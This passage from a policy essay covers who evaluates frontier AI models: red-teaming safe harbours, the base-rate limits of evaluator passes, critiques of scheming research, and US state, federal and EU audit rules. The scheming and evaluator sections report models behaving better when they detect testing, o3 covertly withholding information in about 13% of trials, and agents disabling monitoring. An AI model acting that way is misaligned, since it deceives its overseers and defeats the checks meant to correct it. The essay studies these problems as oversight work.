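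Uninvited testers also need a kind of permission, because they have to accept the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, which is what someone testing a jailbreak does. The developer can close the tester's account, and the tester may fear a lawsuit. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the site, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data. A US federal court had concluded a year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main hacking law. That protects researchers from prosecution but doesn't stop a company from closing their accounts.

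In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and several hundred researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The first is a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. The second is to stop closing these testers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to a tester who can no longer log in. Developers could do this, for example, by letting universities vouch for researchers or by offering a proper appeal.

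Developers have met these requests only in part. Uninvited testers who join the reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks become invited testers and need consent to publish. Several disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks, so people testing for them can't rely on whatever protection those programmes offer. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected an exemption to US copyright law that would have let researchers bypass technical protections on AI systems to study bias and similar harms. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

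A legal safe harbour would make it easier to check an invited evaluator's work, but only on models that the public can use. Nobody can repeat METR's tests of developers' internal models unless those developers invite a second evaluator.

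## Who checks the evaluators, and what does the law require?

Even an honest evaluator with good access makes mistakes, and if nobody can repeat its test, nobody may notice them. If it reports a danger that isn't there, the developer may lose sales or delay a release, so developers have good reason to contest false alarms. Deployers and outsiders suffer the harm when the evaluator misses a real danger, but hardly anyone has a reason to look for these false passes until something goes wrong.

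### What a pass means

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are unsafe. Its test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones, so it passes 4 unsafe models and 931 safe ones. Only 0.4% of the models that pass are unsafe, but 98% of the models were safe to begin with, so a certifier that passed everything without testing would have been right 98% of the time. The evaluator also fails 16 unsafe models and 49 safe ones, so three-quarters of the models it fails are safe.

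If 200 of the 1,000 models were unsafe, the same test would pass 40 unsafe models and 760 safe ones, so 5% of the passes would be wrong. To judge how reliable a pass is, a reader therefore needs to know the test's miss rate and roughly how common the danger is. Both are hard to estimate for a hazard such as sabotage, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous.

A second evaluator can help or hurt, depending on what it checks. The table uses the earlier case with 20 unsafe models and assumes that the second evaluator has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. A false alarm costs the developer 2, and a false pass costs everyone else 200.

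| Arrangement | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Cost to developers | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 4 | 49 | 98 | 800 |
| Two evaluators test every model, and it must pass both | 0.8 | 95.6 | 191 | 160 |
| A second evaluator retests only the failures and can overturn them | 7.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 1,440 |

The third arrangement is the best for developers and the worst for everyone else. Developers tend to ask for something like it, because they appeal against failures and never against passes. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it went back only to the staff who had given worrying answers in its survey.

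The second arrangement works only if the evaluators make different mistakes. If they use the same test, they will miss the same 4 models. Models released in 2026 increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If they behave better as a result, all their evaluators could wrongly pass them.

### Weak tests and thin staffing

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), published in July by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, criticised tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals that its developer would not want. It compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read human abilities into the animals' behaviour, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a theory that could have proved them wrong. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in AI research. Some studies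 reported a few alarming transcripts but not how often the behaviour occurred, or had no comparison condition. Some told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and then presented its ruthless behaviour as a finding.

These criticisms have reasonable replies. Apollo Research's best-known study, from December 2024, tested whether models could scheme when given a strong goal, not how often they would in ordinary use, so it made sense to instruct them firmly. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published rates from a much larger set of tests, in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have shared, about 13% of the time. Those rates answer the complaint about anecdotes, but they don't settle whether "scheming" is the right word, since a model might hide something because it misunderstood its instructions. An agent that disables its monitoring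 is a problem for the deployer whatever the cause, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix it.

Evaluators also work with little time and few people. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so a financially independent evaluator can still overlook the same risks as the developer's staff. Kalkar and colleagues argue for a wider evaluation market than the one now forming, and several of them have an interest in that conclusion because they work for organisations that could sell evaluations.

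### How to keep evaluators accurate

Testing evaluators on problems with known answers can measure how often they miss something. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this proficiency testing, which forensic laboratories already use. Anthropic ran something similar for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and had no access to its training data, failed. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, but a regulator could repeat the exercise with every evaluator it approves.

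Evaluators that publish their methods let rivals find errors, and they can still keep their test questions secret. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators record their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing, and label anything they find by later exploration. Otherwise an evaluator could run 20 tests and report only the three with interesting results.

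They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an official outcome. If an evaluator can only pass or fail a system, a developer that withholds records may get a pass by default.

Repeated testing matters because AI systems are less predictable than ordinary software. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers shared guidance on automated tests by third parties. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and a shared method would make it easier for one country's institute to check another's result.

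Familiarity with a developer can bias an evaluator even when no money is involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce that bias and the risk of capture. It also warns that a developer can undermine an assessment by controlling the evaluator's notes and records. The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn how the company works before it can find subtle problems.

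AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers evaluators' access and conflicts of interest, though Bak-Coleman finds it too loose on conflicts. A more basic problem is that outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluation met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to documented evaluations, but had to judge access and independence from observable signs because the contracts were secret. Such a standard would be much more useful if evaluators had to publish the terms on which they worked.

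Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit should state how much confidence it justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the audit involves | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Yes |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
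| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels would stop a developer from presenting a week of black-box testing as a full inspection. They also make clear that no auditor today can rule out deliberate deception by a developer. Someone still has to check that an audit labelled AAL-2 meets that standard. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. No such body exists for AI, but lawmakers have begun to create parts of one.

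### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first US laws on who may audit AI. One creates a compulsory register of auditors, and the other creates an optional status with stricter requirements. Neither law requires developers or deployers to get an audit.

The register comes from AB 1405, whose text CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a study of a hazard that no state law addresses may fall outside the rules.

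The independence rules are fairly detailed. A registered auditor may not

- audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count;
- evaluate its own work, such as a system it designed for the client;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit;
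- let an individual seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor can now accept a job with the client the day after the audit ends, and hoping for an offer could influence the report as much as receiving one.

The auditor's report must give the scope, the results with supporting documents, possible remedies for each deficiency, and a signed statement that the audit followed the law. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This information would help readers avoid mistaking a narrow audit for a broad one. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the client. The state will publish information about auditors, including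 their methods, but the law does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the law protects the auditor's staff when they do. The state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on independence and reporting. This should quickly bring experienced firms into a small field, but their professional rules come from financial auditing, and a firm that carefully avoids conflicts of interest may still know little about testing AI.

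The optional status comes from SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency, a state body, will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their staff, methods, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Each must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding, and must describe and justify any redactions. The agency can suspend or end a designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

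According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a separate standards commission. The enacted law assigns the work to the existing agency and requires it to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies will therefore have a say in the criteria for their own evaluators. They also have knowledge the agency lacks, and because they are rivals, they may object to criteria that favour one of them.

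SB 813 encourages audits through liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq (2026) takes this to mean that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer might therefore get some credit for a lenient audit, while a strict one would leave a list of deficiencies for the plaintiff's lawyers to request. Courts may well consider the audit's quality too, but until they do, the provision rewards having an audit more clearly than passing a strict one.

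Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and open the register during 2027, although registration stays optional until 2029. The order also required the agency to submit recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside the leading developers, having them check the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch", verifiable by the government, for the most advanced models.

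### Other states and the federal bill

Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law names no authority to approve them. California will regulate auditors but, unlike Illinois, will not require audits. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases.

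The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It has gone to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, but isn't law. The bill would set different duties for two sizes of developer, measured over the previous three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

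The bill would apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor wouldn't need a licence. The developer would then have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, with a justification for each redaction. A developer could pass the audit by promising little in its framework. The bill limits this by letting the government set minimum contents for frameworks and by making developers publish their reasons for any significant change.

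A "very large" developer, one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which is harder than judging whether the developer had kept its promises. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any limits on that access. At least every six months, it would have to submit a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read it first and persuade the verifier to soften it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the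 model.

Under the revocation rules, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. A false alarm would carry no such penalty. On its own, this rule would push verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and would rather hire ones that raised fewer objections. I expect the pressure to please developers to be stronger in ordinary years, since a client can leave at any time and the government may take a long time to discover a false pass. Random retests and assigned verifiers, as in Gujarat's pollution audits, would help correct this.

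### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess a model in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if it can show that the model is as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

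The shortage of evaluators matters legally because of the second exception. The fewer qualified evaluators there are, the more often a developer can truthfully report that it found none. Signatories also commit to give some outside researchers free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing within agreed rules. This is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues asked for.

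The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything available to a developer's own employees. That would be deeper access than most invited evaluators get, and it would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to be evaluated.

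| Rule | Status | Who must accept outside evaluation? | What must the evaluator have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Nobody | Registration and independence from the client |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by May 2027 | Nobody | Proven expertise, for the optional status |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Large developers, every year | Competence and financial independence |
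| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large and very large developers | A federal licence to assess very large developers |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supporting a binding law | Signatories, with exceptions | Qualifications and independence |

### Too many standards

Critics of the state laws complain that a developer could face a different audit in every state. Obernolte and Franklin, another sponsor of the federal bill, want national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Uniform standards would also help readers, because a pass would mean the same thing everywhere. SB 813 would partly align audits by telling the agency to match its criteria to existing standards and, where practicable, to accept similar audits done for other purposes.

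The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk duties, including audits, on developers, and its sponsors name Illinois's law as a target. State rules for deployers would survive, so New York City could keep its hiring audits. Very large developers wouldn't need a licensed verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take them on. If the new office licensed nobody, that duty would never begin, even though the state duties might already be gone. The annual compliance audits would still go ahead, but they cover an easier question than the verifiers would.

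*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. The office would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, licensing and conflicts of interest. State audit laws could therefore lapse before federal assessments are in place. Congress could prevent that gap by leaving the state laws in force until the first federal assessments are complete.

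### Too few evaluators

Laws can create demand for audits much faster than universities and companies can train auditors. METR is one of the best-funded evaluators, and its first report, on four developers, took a major effort. The FRONTIER Act would require at least two reports a year on every very large developer. With too few evaluators, the work would be rushed, or the same few people would assess every company and make the same mistakes about all of them.

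Supporters reply that demand will attract new firms. The bill also lets verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole, so a small biosecurity group could contribute without becoming a large firm. The supply of expertise could plausibly grow in these ways over several years, but in the first few, a strict licensing standard would leave very few verifiers and a lax one would license firms that can't find many problems. Starting with the largest developers, as the bill does, makes sense while expertise is scarce. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve verification for uses whose risks justify it, so the same model may need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

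They object, however, that most of these laws cover only catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither a biased hiring tool nor a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would qualify. The best defence of the narrow scope is that the law adds most where buyers have almost no reason to pay for protection, as with catastrophes that would mostly hurt strangers. But that argument also applies to hiring software, because the job applicants it rejects aren't the ones buying it.

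### Private rule-makers

Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the government would approve or reject the plan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees this as a strength because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Department of Commerce. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, argues that the bill sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods under the threat of losing their licences. Writing a test into statute would be a mistake because models outgrow benchmarks within months.

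The public standard is vague, though. Under it, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Competent verifiers could disagree widely about that, which would make it worthwhile to shop for a lenient one. Weighing a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic is also a political judgement that voters might not want a contractor to make. Kalkar and colleagues would leave such decisions to lawmakers and have verifiers check only whether a system meets stated requirements.

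Industry critics, by contrast, worry that audits would go too far. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint that the June draft's auditing regime was "aggressive" and demanded too much data from developers. The July bill would let developers impose confidentiality rules and on-site review, though for licensed verifiers these must be narrowly tailored to protect secrets. It would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to an outside check on the whole system.
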